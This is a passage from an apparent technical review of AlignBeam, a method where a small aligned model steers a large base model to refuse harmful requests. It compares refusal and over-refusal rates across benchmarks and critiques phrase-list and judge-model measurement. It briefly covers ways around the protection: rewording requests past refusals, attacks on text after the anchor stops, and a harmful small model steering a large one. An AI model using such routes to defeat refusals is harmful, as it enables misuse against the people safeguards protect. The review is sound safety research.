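The paper concludes that the anchor's training drives the refusals, rather than the wording of the prompt. The results mostly support this, since the judge score is 82.6% even with no prompt, against 49.1% for the target alone. But having a prompt still matters, as adding two lines of text raises the score by nine points. The long and short prompts get the same judge score, but the long one produces fewer matched phrases, so it probably led the anchor to refuse in different words.

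Giving a similar instruction to the target instead lowered Llama's own refusals on this test from 15.0% to 10.2%. The instruction helps only when given to the anchor, because it raises the anchor's preference for refusing, which is used in the log-odds condition.

When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct replaced the usual Qwen anchor, AlignBeam appeared to have stopped working when measured by string matching, but its judge scores were the best of any anchor tried on this target. The last column gives the Qwen anchor's results for comparison.

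| Test set | Llama anchor alone, judge | Target with Llama anchor, string match | Target with Llama anchor, judge | Target with Qwen anchor, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 99.8 | 7.1 | 99.6 | 98.3 |
| HarmBench, standard | 95.2 | 13.2 | 97.0 | 91.6 |
| HarmBench, contextual | 98.4 | 14.5 | 98.4 | 80.7 |
| Sorry-Bench | 83.6 | 11.1 | 85.9 | 74.3 |

The phrase list contains "I cannot" but not "I can't", so a reply that says only "I can't help with that" would count as compliance. Llama's tuned models often refuse this way. Chawla and colleagues also blame the phrase list for the Llama anchor's 85.9% on Sorry-Bench, but that score comes from a judge, which doesn't use the list. The score is also more than 11 points better than the Qwen anchor's.

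This is the only one of their experiments on a base target where the anchor's own scores are available, and the clearest evidence about transfer. On all four tests, the steered base model did about as well as the anchor does alone. Its slightly better results on two of them may come from the safety prompt. So very little was lost in transfer, at least when the anchor is as large as its target and shares its vocabulary. Nobody would use this pairing in practice, because the anchor could answer by itself, but the result suggests that the anchor's own behaviour limits how well the steered model can do.

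How an anchor words its refusals can also affect whether the large model refuses. The $R$ in the log-odds condition is a particular token, and the anchor has to raise its odds less if the large model already gives it a fairly high probability. This is why Xu and colleagues trained SafeDecoding's expert on refusals that the target had written itself. They argue that training on public data can shift an expert's first tokens so far that its likely words no longer overlap with the target's, and the result may be ungrammatical. The match doesn't have to be exact, though, because an expert they trained on responses from several models protected Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco about as well as each model's own expert did.

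### Anchor size

Chawla and colleagues ran the best test of anchor size. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Base as the target and compared two tuned anchors from the same family, with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, using several methods. The table gives the percentage of replies that a judge rated harmless.

| Method | HarmBench standard, 0.5B anchor | HarmBench standard, 7B anchor | Sorry-Bench, 0.5B anchor | Sorry-Bench, 7B anchor |
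|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 47.3 | 47.3 | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| SafeDecoding | 59.3 | 87.4 | 53.9 | 63.0 |
| Proxy-tuning | 62.3 | 88.6 | 50.9 | 70.2 |
| Contrastive decoding | 63.5 | 95.8 | 52.5 | 70.5 |
| Contrastive decoding, top tokens only | 64.7 | 88.6 | 52.3 | 64.8 |
| AlignBeam | 80.2 | 98.2 | 72.3 | 77.3 |

The larger anchor does better under every method, but Chawla and colleagues conclude that size matters less than calibration, by which they mean how well an anchor separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Their evidence is that the 0.5B anchor also refuses far more harmless requests.

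The experiment can't separate the effect of the anchor's size from that of its calibration, because the two anchors differ in both. If the 7B anchor does better, the reason could be its size, its calibration, or some difference in training. Its size may also improve its calibration, in which case the two aren't competing explanations. Separating them would require anchors of one size with different safety training, or anchors of several sizes that refuse equally well when run alone.

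Released models are poorly suited to testing this. *Refuse without Refusal* points out that refusal varies widely between them and that their developers don't disclose the alignment data, so nobody can tell which factor is responsible. A better experiment would train the anchors from scratch on the same examples. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *SafeAligner*. They fine-tuned one model on safe answers to 628 harmful requests and a second on harmful answers to the same requests, then used the difference between the two models' probabilities to steer a third. Repeating that training at several sizes would vary model size while holding the data constant.

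Indirect evidence suggests that size alone is a poor guide. Mistral-7B-Instruct has 7 billion parameters but complies with most harmful requests. Gan and colleagues got their worst results from the largest of their three small anchors. Fei and colleagues compared small and large tuned models at the positions that alignment changes, and found the lowest agreement in the OLMo pair, although its two models were closer in size than those in the Llama or Gemma pairs. These comparisons all mix size with training, but they show that an anchor that is larger, either in absolute terms or relative to the large model, can be worse.

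On WildJailbreak, the smaller Qwen anchor did slightly better under AlignBeam, with 38.6% of replies rated harmless against 35.1%. This is probably because it refuses more readily in general, rather than because it detects disguised harmful requests.

The 7B column is also hardly a test of steering. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the tuned version of the target. If proxy-tuning subtracted that anchor's own base model, as it normally does, it subtracted the target from itself:

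$$z_L + (z_A - z_S) = z_L + z_A - z_L = z_A$$

At standard strength, this is the anchor's output. The 0.5B column is the only test of whether a small model can steer a much larger one. In that column, proxy-tuning improved the HarmBench score by 15 points.

### Comparing the methods

The same table is the widest comparison of methods on harmful requests to a base model. AlignBeam leads on both tests with both anchors, and its lead is largest with the small anchor, at more than 15 points over the next-best method. With the 7B anchor, contrastive decoding comes within 3 points of AlignBeam on HarmBench's standard requests and beats it on the contextual ones, 90.3% to 87.1%.

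AlignBeam's developers ran this comparison in their own software, and some of their choices may have favoured their method. They list AlignBeam's default settings, an α of 0.5 and a depth of six, for every method. Standard proxy-tuning has a strength of 1 and runs at every token, and SafeDecoding normally uses an α of 3. Xu and colleagues found that SafeDecoding's results on Vicuna stopped improving only once α reached about 3, so at 0.5 it was probably well short of its best. SafeDecoding also normally relies on an expert made from the target model, but here it had an ordinary tuned model.

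Because of the cancellation above, proxy-tuning with the 7B anchor at its usual full strength would choose the same opening tokens as the anchor. Yet it scored 88.6% on HarmBench, while AlignBeam scored 98.2%. Either proxy-tuning ran below full strength, or something other than the mixing rule accounts for much of the gap. Other possible causes include AlignBeam's safety prompt, its judge and its limit on how much the target may write after a refusal. Chawla and colleagues ran the competing methods with three replies each, but they don't say whether those methods also used the prompt or the limit.

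The proxy-tuning software recalculates the offset at every token from the text so far, as Liu and colleagues define it. The proposed explanation that it subtracts a fixed "unsafe direction" each time is therefore wrong. For a Qwen target, the large base model has refusals similar to those the subtraction removes, and these largely make up for the loss. The subtraction of refusals learned in pretraining therefore isn't a convincing explanation here either.

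Some of the margins are also unreliable. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-8B-Base, AlignBeam's biggest lead over proxy-tuning came on HarmBench's 62 contextual requests. With the Llama target, changing only the random seed moved AlignBeam's refusal rate on those requests from 79.0% to 64.5%. Its combined rate on the 687 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench's standard set moved by less than one percentage point.

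Methods often do worse when tested by researchers who are proposing a competing method. Huang and colleagues found that SafeDecoding raised Qwen1.5-7B-Chat's average safety score under five jailbreak methods from 1.83 to 2.39 out of 5, while their own method, SafeAligner, reached 4.24. SafeDecoding made no difference against one of those jailbreaks, AutoDAN, although Xu and colleagues had reported that it cut AutoDAN's success rate against Vicuna from 88% to zero. Both results may be right, since the target models differ and each needs its own expert model.

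Fei and colleagues had less reason to favor either averaging or adding (proxy-tuning), because their method, Nudging, does neither. On 11 general benchmarks, averaging scored 48.0 and proxy-tuning 53.2 for Llama 2. For Gemma 2, averaging scored higher, at 65.9 against 61.2, and for OLMo the two were almost level. These benchmarks don't test refusal, and every comparison on harmful requests so far comes from a team with its own method to promote.

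### The target's own tendency to refuse

The log-odds condition starts from the large model's own preference, so a target that already tends to refuse should need less help. This affects how much a method appears to achieve. AlignBeam raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on AdvBench by 77 points and Qwen3-8B-Base's by only 4, from 92%.

It has much less effect on the target's final refusal rate. The table gives string-match refusal rates for six targets with the same 3B anchor.

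| Target | HarmBench standard, alone | HarmBench standard, steered | Sorry-Bench, alone | Sorry-Bench, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.0 | 79.6 | 10.9 | 61.4 |
| Medical Llama 3 8B | 16.8 | 78.4 | 18.0 | 63.2 |
| Financial Llama 3 8B | 23.4 | 79.6 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 61.7 | 80.8 | 39.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.6 | 71.9 | 9.8 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 12.6 | 63.5 | 13.2 | 45.0 |

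The four 8B models start as much as 47 points apart on HarmBench and finish within 3 points of each other. On Sorry-Bench they start 44 points apart and finish within 5. Chawla and colleagues don't remark on this, but it fits the condition for averaging. At a weight of 0.5, a confident anchor overrides a less confident target, so the anchor's decision usually stands. The models should therefore finish near the anchor's own refusal rate, as the experiment with the Llama anchor also suggested. Measuring the Qwen anchor alone on both benchmarks would be an easy way to check this.

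The last two targets fall short of that level. The 70B model may have more confident preferences, or it may refuse in words that the list doesn't include. Its AdvBench judge score, which is as good as the 8B model's, supports the second explanation. Part of the maths model's shortfall comes from the tokens that AlignBeam drops in translation. Keeping the first piece of each dropped token raised the model's refusal rate from 63.5% to 71.3% on HarmBench and from 45.0% to 57.3% on Sorry-Bench.

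The target's own tendency to refuse matters more in SafeDecoding, which scores a refusal word only if the target ranks it reasonably high. Xu and colleagues sent plain AdvBench requests to models that differed widely in how often they refused, and counted the replies with no refusal phrase. SafeDecoding cut the share of such replies from 8% to 0% for Vicuna, from 28% to 2% for Guanaco and from 80% to 18% for Falcon. For Dolphin, an uncensored model, the share fell only from 90% to 66%. Both the target and the expert may have contributed to Dolphin's weak result, because each expert is a fine-tuned copy of its target. Dolphin refused so rarely that Xu and colleagues had to instruct it to reject requests before they could collect any refusals to train on.

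For proxy-tuning at standard strength, regrouping the condition shows which preference matters:

$$\log\frac{\tilde P(R)}{\tilde P(C)} = (z_A^R - z_A^C) + \left[(z_L^R - z_L^C) - (z_S^R - z_S^C)\right]$$

The first term is the anchor's log-odds of refusing. The bracket is the difference between the two base models' log-odds. If these are equal, the bracket is zero and the anchor's behaviour carries over unchanged. The combined model refuses less often than the anchor when the large base model is more likely to comply than the small one, and more often when it is less likely. The large base model's refusal rate therefore helps little in predicting the result unless you also know the small base model's.

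Nobody has tested this by changing only the target's tendency to refuse. *Beyond Safe Data* trained base models with and without safety reflections in their pretraining text, so pairing the same anchor with each of them would show how much the starting point matters. The question will come up more often as base models pick up refusals in pretraining. *MLLMEraser* (2025) reports that the 7B base version of Qwen2-VL, which handles images as well as text, refused sensitive requests without any dedicated safety training.

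## What refusal rates show, and the costs beside them

Most of AlignBeam's refusal rates come from string matching, which missed nearly all of the tuned Llama anchor's refusals. Judges also make mistakes, so whether a model looks safe can depend on the measure used. A method that refuses harmful requests well may still be a poor choice if it refuses too many harmless ones, slows the model down, or does no better than a simpler method.

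### Where phrase lists go wrong

The table below shows how the two main measures would count five kinds of reply to a harmful request. The middle column uses the 22-phrase list from Chawla and colleagues, and the last column uses the judge released with HarmBench.

| Reply | String match | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| "I cannot help with that" | Refusal | Harmless |
| "I can't help with that" | No refusal | Harmless |
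| An apology, then the instructions | Refusal | Harmful |
| The instructions, with a warning that this is illegal | Refusal | Harmful |
| Rambling or repetition | No refusal | Harmless |

The case in the fourth row arises because the list includes the single words "illegal" and "harmful". These words probably inflated some results for unsteered models. Chawla and colleagues think cautionary remarks explain why their financial model seemed to refuse so many of WildJailbreak's requests before steering.

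Phrase lists can fail badly at detecting refusals in ordinary text. In *CompOrca*, Glass and Miron (2026) had a judge model read all 4.2 million examples in OpenOrca, a public collection of instructions and replies, five times each and mark the replies that did not deliver what the user asked for. A popular phrase list missed 94% of these noncompliant replies, and 81% of the replies it flagged as refusals were compliant. The test was harsh because the list was meant for short, formulaic replies to jailbreaks, while many of the noncompliant replies only pointed out that a passage didn't contain the answer.

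String matching against lists of refusal phrases does much better on replies to XSTest. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it agreed with human labels 90.0% of the time, compared with 96.3% for WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise refusals. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) first studied how each model words its refusals and chose phrases to fit. String matching with those phrases came within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-4's count for one model and 1.2 for another.

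A base model has no standard wording for refusals, so string matching, which looks for a list of stock phrases, can miss them. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measured over-refusal on XSTest for several versions of Gemma. The base version's rate was 0.4% by string matching and 3.2% by a classifier. Steering makes a base model use the small aligned model's stock phrases, so some of the measured gain may come from refusals that the base model was already making but the list missed.

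### Where judges go wrong

On AdvBench, AlignBeam raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate by 77 points, measured by string matching, but raised the share of replies that the judge rated harmless by only 46. For anyone mainly worried about harm, 46 points is the better estimate, because the unsteered model often rambled, and turning a rambling reply into a refusal makes the model clearer without preventing any harm. Chawla and colleagues chose string matching as their main measure because they consider it conservative, but these results don't support their description of the gain it shows as a lower bound on the real one.

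A different judge can make the opposite mistake and label meaningless text unsafe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on multiple-choice questions. Some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled many of these replies unsafe.

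The AlignBeam results may contain the same error. On the 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench test set, Llama Guard rated only 11.0% of unsteered Llama-3.1-8B's replies safe, although 30.0% contained a refusal phrase. HarmBench's judge rated about half of the same model's replies harmless on AdvBench and HarmBench. The comparison is not clean because the requests differ, but a base model's score depends a lot on the judge.

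Wording can sway judges too, and steering adds apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judge models and found that apologetic language alone could skew their preferences between two sources by up to 98%. A judge could therefore favour a reply that apologises and then complies. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changes such as a different output style raised a judge's miss rate for harmful replies by up to 24 percentage points.

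Judges are least reliable when someone is trying to get around a model's refusals. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 6,442 samples from tests of such attempts. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and they tended to overestimate how often attacks succeeded. Scores on WildJailbreak are therefore more doubtful than scores on AdvBench's blunt requests. For plain requests, Chawla and colleagues cite about 93% agreement between HarmBench's judge and human testers.

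The AlignBeam safety tests stopped every reply at 150 tokens, or sooner if it opened with a refusal, so neither measure counted harmful text that would have come later or refusals that would have followed a long preamble. No human checked the replies.

### How many harmless requests the models refuse

An anchor passes on to the target both its refusals of harmful requests and its mistakes about harmless ones. The refusal rates here are percentages from the AlignBeam experiments, measured by string matching. Chawla and colleagues don't give the unsteered rates for the Qwen target.

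| Target | Anchor | OR-Bench-Hard, alone | OR-Bench-Hard, steered | XSTest, alone | XSTest, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 11.0 | 22.3 | 5.6 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 8.2 | 30.2 | 3.3 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | 41.1 | – | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | – | 62.8 | – | 78.9 |

OR-Bench-Hard is the more informative test because all its prompts are meant to be safe. Steering doubled the 8B Llama model's refusals on it and nearly quadrupled the 70B model's. The rates would be much lower on everyday requests, since Cui and colleagues built this subset from safe prompts that at least three leading models had refused. But refusals also rose from 10% to 26% on JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests, which were not selected because models had refused them.

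The XSTest figures that Chawla and colleagues present as over-refusal don't measure it. Their paper lists 450 prompts, the size of the full test, and *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 200 unsafe prompts that a model should normally refuse. A perfect model would therefore refuse 44.4% of the full set. A rate of 40.0% means 180 refusals, and all, some or none of them could be mistakes.

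With the 0.5B anchor, the model refused too many safe prompts. Its 78.9% refusal rate is 355 refusals out of 450 prompts. Only 200 of those prompts were unsafe, so the model refused at least 155 of the 250 safe ones, or 62%.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta tuned, gets an XSTest judge score of 44.4%, exactly the share of unsafe prompts in the test. The score therefore seems to count unsafe prompts that the model handled safely. If so, the score of about 40% that every steering method gets is close to the best possible result. Chawla and colleagues take it as a floor on over-refusal that comes from the anchor, probably because of the same mix-up.

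Two runs with the same settings gave conflicting results, and the conflict is unexplained. At a mixing weight of 0.5 and a depth of six, the 8B Llama model refused 24.4% of XSTest in the test that varied the mixing weight, but 40.0% in the main run. Changing the random seed moved the main result only between 40.0% and 45.6%, so chance is an unlikely cause. Depending on the run, AlignBeam raised XSTest refusals by 18 or 34 points, and OR-Bench-Hard refusals by 5 or 11.

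String matching can also exaggerate over-refusal. If a user asks how to kill time at the airport, a model may first decline to promote harmful activities and then suggest some shops. A phrase list would count this reply the same as a full refusal, but Röttger and colleagues call it a partial refusal and count it separately. When they read the replies of a 70B Llama 2 chat model with its original system prompt, they found full refusals for 38% of the safe prompts and partial refusals for another 21.6%.

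The list can also hide over-refusal. It missed nearly all of the tuned Llama anchor's refusals on AdvBench, so the 14.0% refusal rate it gave for the model steered by that anchor on OR-Bench-Hard is meaningless. That rate can't be treated as an improvement on the 22.3% recorded with the Qwen anchor.

Mixing for 20 tokens instead of six raised refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from 22.8% to 32.4%, a real drawback for models that need the longer mix. Raising the mixing weight above 0.25 made almost no difference.

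### A harmful test set counted as harmless

OR-Bench also has a "toxic" set, which Chawla and colleagues describe as harmless prompts that look dangerous. With AlignBeam, the 8B Llama model's refusals on this set rose from 12.3% to 56.8%, which they report as over-refusal.

A higher rejection rate on the 600 toxic prompts is an improvement, because Cui and colleagues included them to catch models that answer everything and count rejecting them as correct. They tested seven models on both this set and AdvBench, and the models ranked in almost the same order on each (a rank correlation of 0.991).

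The judge scores also seem mislabeled. For harmless test sets, Chawla and colleagues define the score as the share of replies the judge considers safe. Yet when they used Llama Guard both to block unsafe replies and to score the results, the score on the toxic set was 0.0%. That makes sense only if the score is the share rated unsafe. If so, AlignBeam cut unsafe replies to the toxic prompts from 53.9% to 20.5% for the 8B model and from 58.6% to 13.8% for the 70B model.

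### Simpler ways to get refusals

Chawla and colleagues compared AlignBeam with several alternatives on Llama-3.1-8B. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of replies to harmful requests that a judge rated harmless, and the last two give string-match refusal rates on harmless requests.

| Method | AdvBench | HarmBench, standard | HarmBench, contextual | Sorry-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | JailbreakBench, harmless |
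|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 52.5 | 49.1 | 53.2 | 34.9 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Fixed refusal opening | 99.0 | 91.6 | 88.7 | 74.5 | 23.7 | 29.0 |
| Llama Guard on requests | 100.0 | 98.8 | 95.2 | 89.8 | 34.5 | 38.0 |
| Llama Guard on replies | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 88.9 | 34.6 | 39.0 |
| AlignBeam | 98.3 | 91.6 | 80.7 | 74.3 | 22.3 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.8 | 95.2 | 98.4 | 83.6 | – | – |

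The fixed refusal opening needs no second model, and it does about as well as AlignBeam on harmless requests too, at least as reported.

But its figures for harmless requests are hard to believe. If every reply starts with "I cannot", every reply contains a phrase on the list, and the refusal rate should be 100% on every test. The software presumably checked only the text after the opening. A user with a harmless question would still see a refusal first, so the real over-refusal rate is probably far above 23.7%. That would make the anchor's ability to tell requests apart much more important than the table shows.

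Llama Guard catches more harmful requests than AlignBeam on every test, but it also blocks more harmless ones, about 12 more in every 100 on both sets. How often it blocks harmless requests depends on the kind of request. When *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) used Llama Guard to check requests to three models, the filter blocked 11.3% of 300 harmless protein-design requests but added only 0.4 to 2.4 points to refusals on XSTest. An operator whose users rarely ask anything that sounds dangerous might therefore lose little by using it. But the filter can only block text, so it won't stop a base model from rambling. It also has 8 billion parameters, more than twice as many as AlignBeam's usual anchor.

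The last row shows the version of the model that Meta tuned directly. It beats AlignBeam on all four tests of harmful requests and needs no second model, so where a good tuned version exists, there is little reason to steer the base model.

It is less clear how the tuned and steered models compare on harmless requests. Cui and colleagues found that the tuned 8B model refused 31.0% of OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 22.3% for the steered base model, but they counted refusals with GPT-4, which catches some that the phrase list used for the steered model misses. At 70B, the tuned model refused only 3.0%, while the steered base model refused 30.2%. That gap is too large to come from the counting method, because the phrase list would have to be wrong about nearly all of the steered model's refusals. The tuned model's low rate may come with fewer refusals of harmful requests, since Cui and colleagues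 also found that Llama 3.1 models answer more toxic prompts than their predecessors.

They found the same trade-off across 32 models. Those that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Most of the jailbreak defences they tried on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B also raised both refusal rates. AlignBeam's extra refusals of harmless requests are therefore normal for this kind of method. The useful comparison is how many harmful replies each method prevents for the same number of wrong refusals, which Chawla and colleagues don't measure.

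### Disguised requests

AlignBeam's weakest result is on WildJailbreak. The share of Llama-3.1-8B's replies that the judge rated harmless rose only from 21.5% to 30.1%, while the tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 62.2%.

AlignBeam therefore closed about a fifth of the gap between the base model and the tuned one, compared with 97% on AdvBench and 81% on Sorry-Bench. Four competing methods of combining models did no better, scoring between 22% and 32% on WildJailbreak with Qwen2.5-7B-Base as the target, whichever anchor they used. Judges are least reliable on these tests, but errors of the usual size would not make 30% a good result.

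This matters more than the high scores on blunt requests if the concern is a determined user, who will reword a request after a refusal. Rewording can get past even well-trained models. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* reports that GPT-5 refused 97.5% of requests to design toxic proteins. When the researchers replaced words with synonyms in 50 such requests, 52% of the attempts produced a sequence that their software predicted to be harmful.

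Chawla and colleagues tested only single English requests of up to 200 tokens. They did not test conversations in which a user builds up to a harmful request over several turns, or attacks by someone who knows how AlignBeam works. Such an attacker would know that the anchor drops out after a few tokens and would have good reason to target the text that follows.

### Speed

On one graphics card, Llama-3.1-8B took 3.3 seconds per reply alone and 16.9 seconds with AlignBeam, about five times as long. About 69% of the time goes on the target model finishing three replies, of which the user sees one, and about 30% on the mixed tokens, so the anchor is not the main cause of the delay. Generating the three replies in parallel would shorten the wait but would not reduce the computation.

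In a setting that uses less compute, the method generates one reply, mixes only three tokens and skips the judge. According to Chawla and colleagues, this takes about twice as long as the base model and keeps roughly 80% of the gain in refusals.

They report similar or larger slowdowns for the alternatives: 2.4 to 3.2 times for the fixed opening, 3.9 to 6.0 times for Llama Guard and 4.9 to 5.4 times for proxy-tuning. These figures reflect their test software more than the methods. A fixed opening adds no work per token, so there is no obvious reason for it to double the running time, and they ran Llama Guard with three replies per request although a filter needs only one. A well-built filter should be considerably faster than AlignBeam's default setting.

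### Accuracy on ordinary tasks

In the reported tests, AlignBeam reduced accuracy only slightly. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct solved 77.0% of 1,319 grade-school maths problems on its own and 76.6% with AlignBeam, a difference of about five problems. The medical model's score on medical questions fell from 13.1% to 12.7%.

Chawla and colleagues measured accuracy with different settings from the ones that produced the refusals. They gave the anchor a permissive prompt instead of the safety prompt, generated one reply instead of three, and left out the judge. A real service receives harmless and harmful requests together, so it would have to use the safety settings for everything, with an unknown loss of accuracy, or add a classifier to choose the settings for each request, though a classifier accurate enough to do that could block the harmful requests itself.

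Another weakness of the medical result is that a score of 13.1% has little room to fall. The questions are multiple-choice, and guessing among four or five options would score higher, so the model was evidently failing to answer in the expected form. The maths result is more convincing. It makes sense that six or even 20 mixed tokens would do little damage to a long solution that the target mostly writes itself.

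### Who controls the anchor

The large model's weights never change, so the protection lasts only while the operator runs the anchor. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the base model alone and get its original behaviour, and an operator who finds the delay or the extra refusals annoying can switch the anchor off. The same is true of a filter. Direct tuning is kept in every copy of the tuned weights, although further training can remove it. Steering therefore suits a company that hosts a model and wants it to refuse, but it does not prevent misuse of weights that are already public. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful small model could also steer a large one towards harmful responses.
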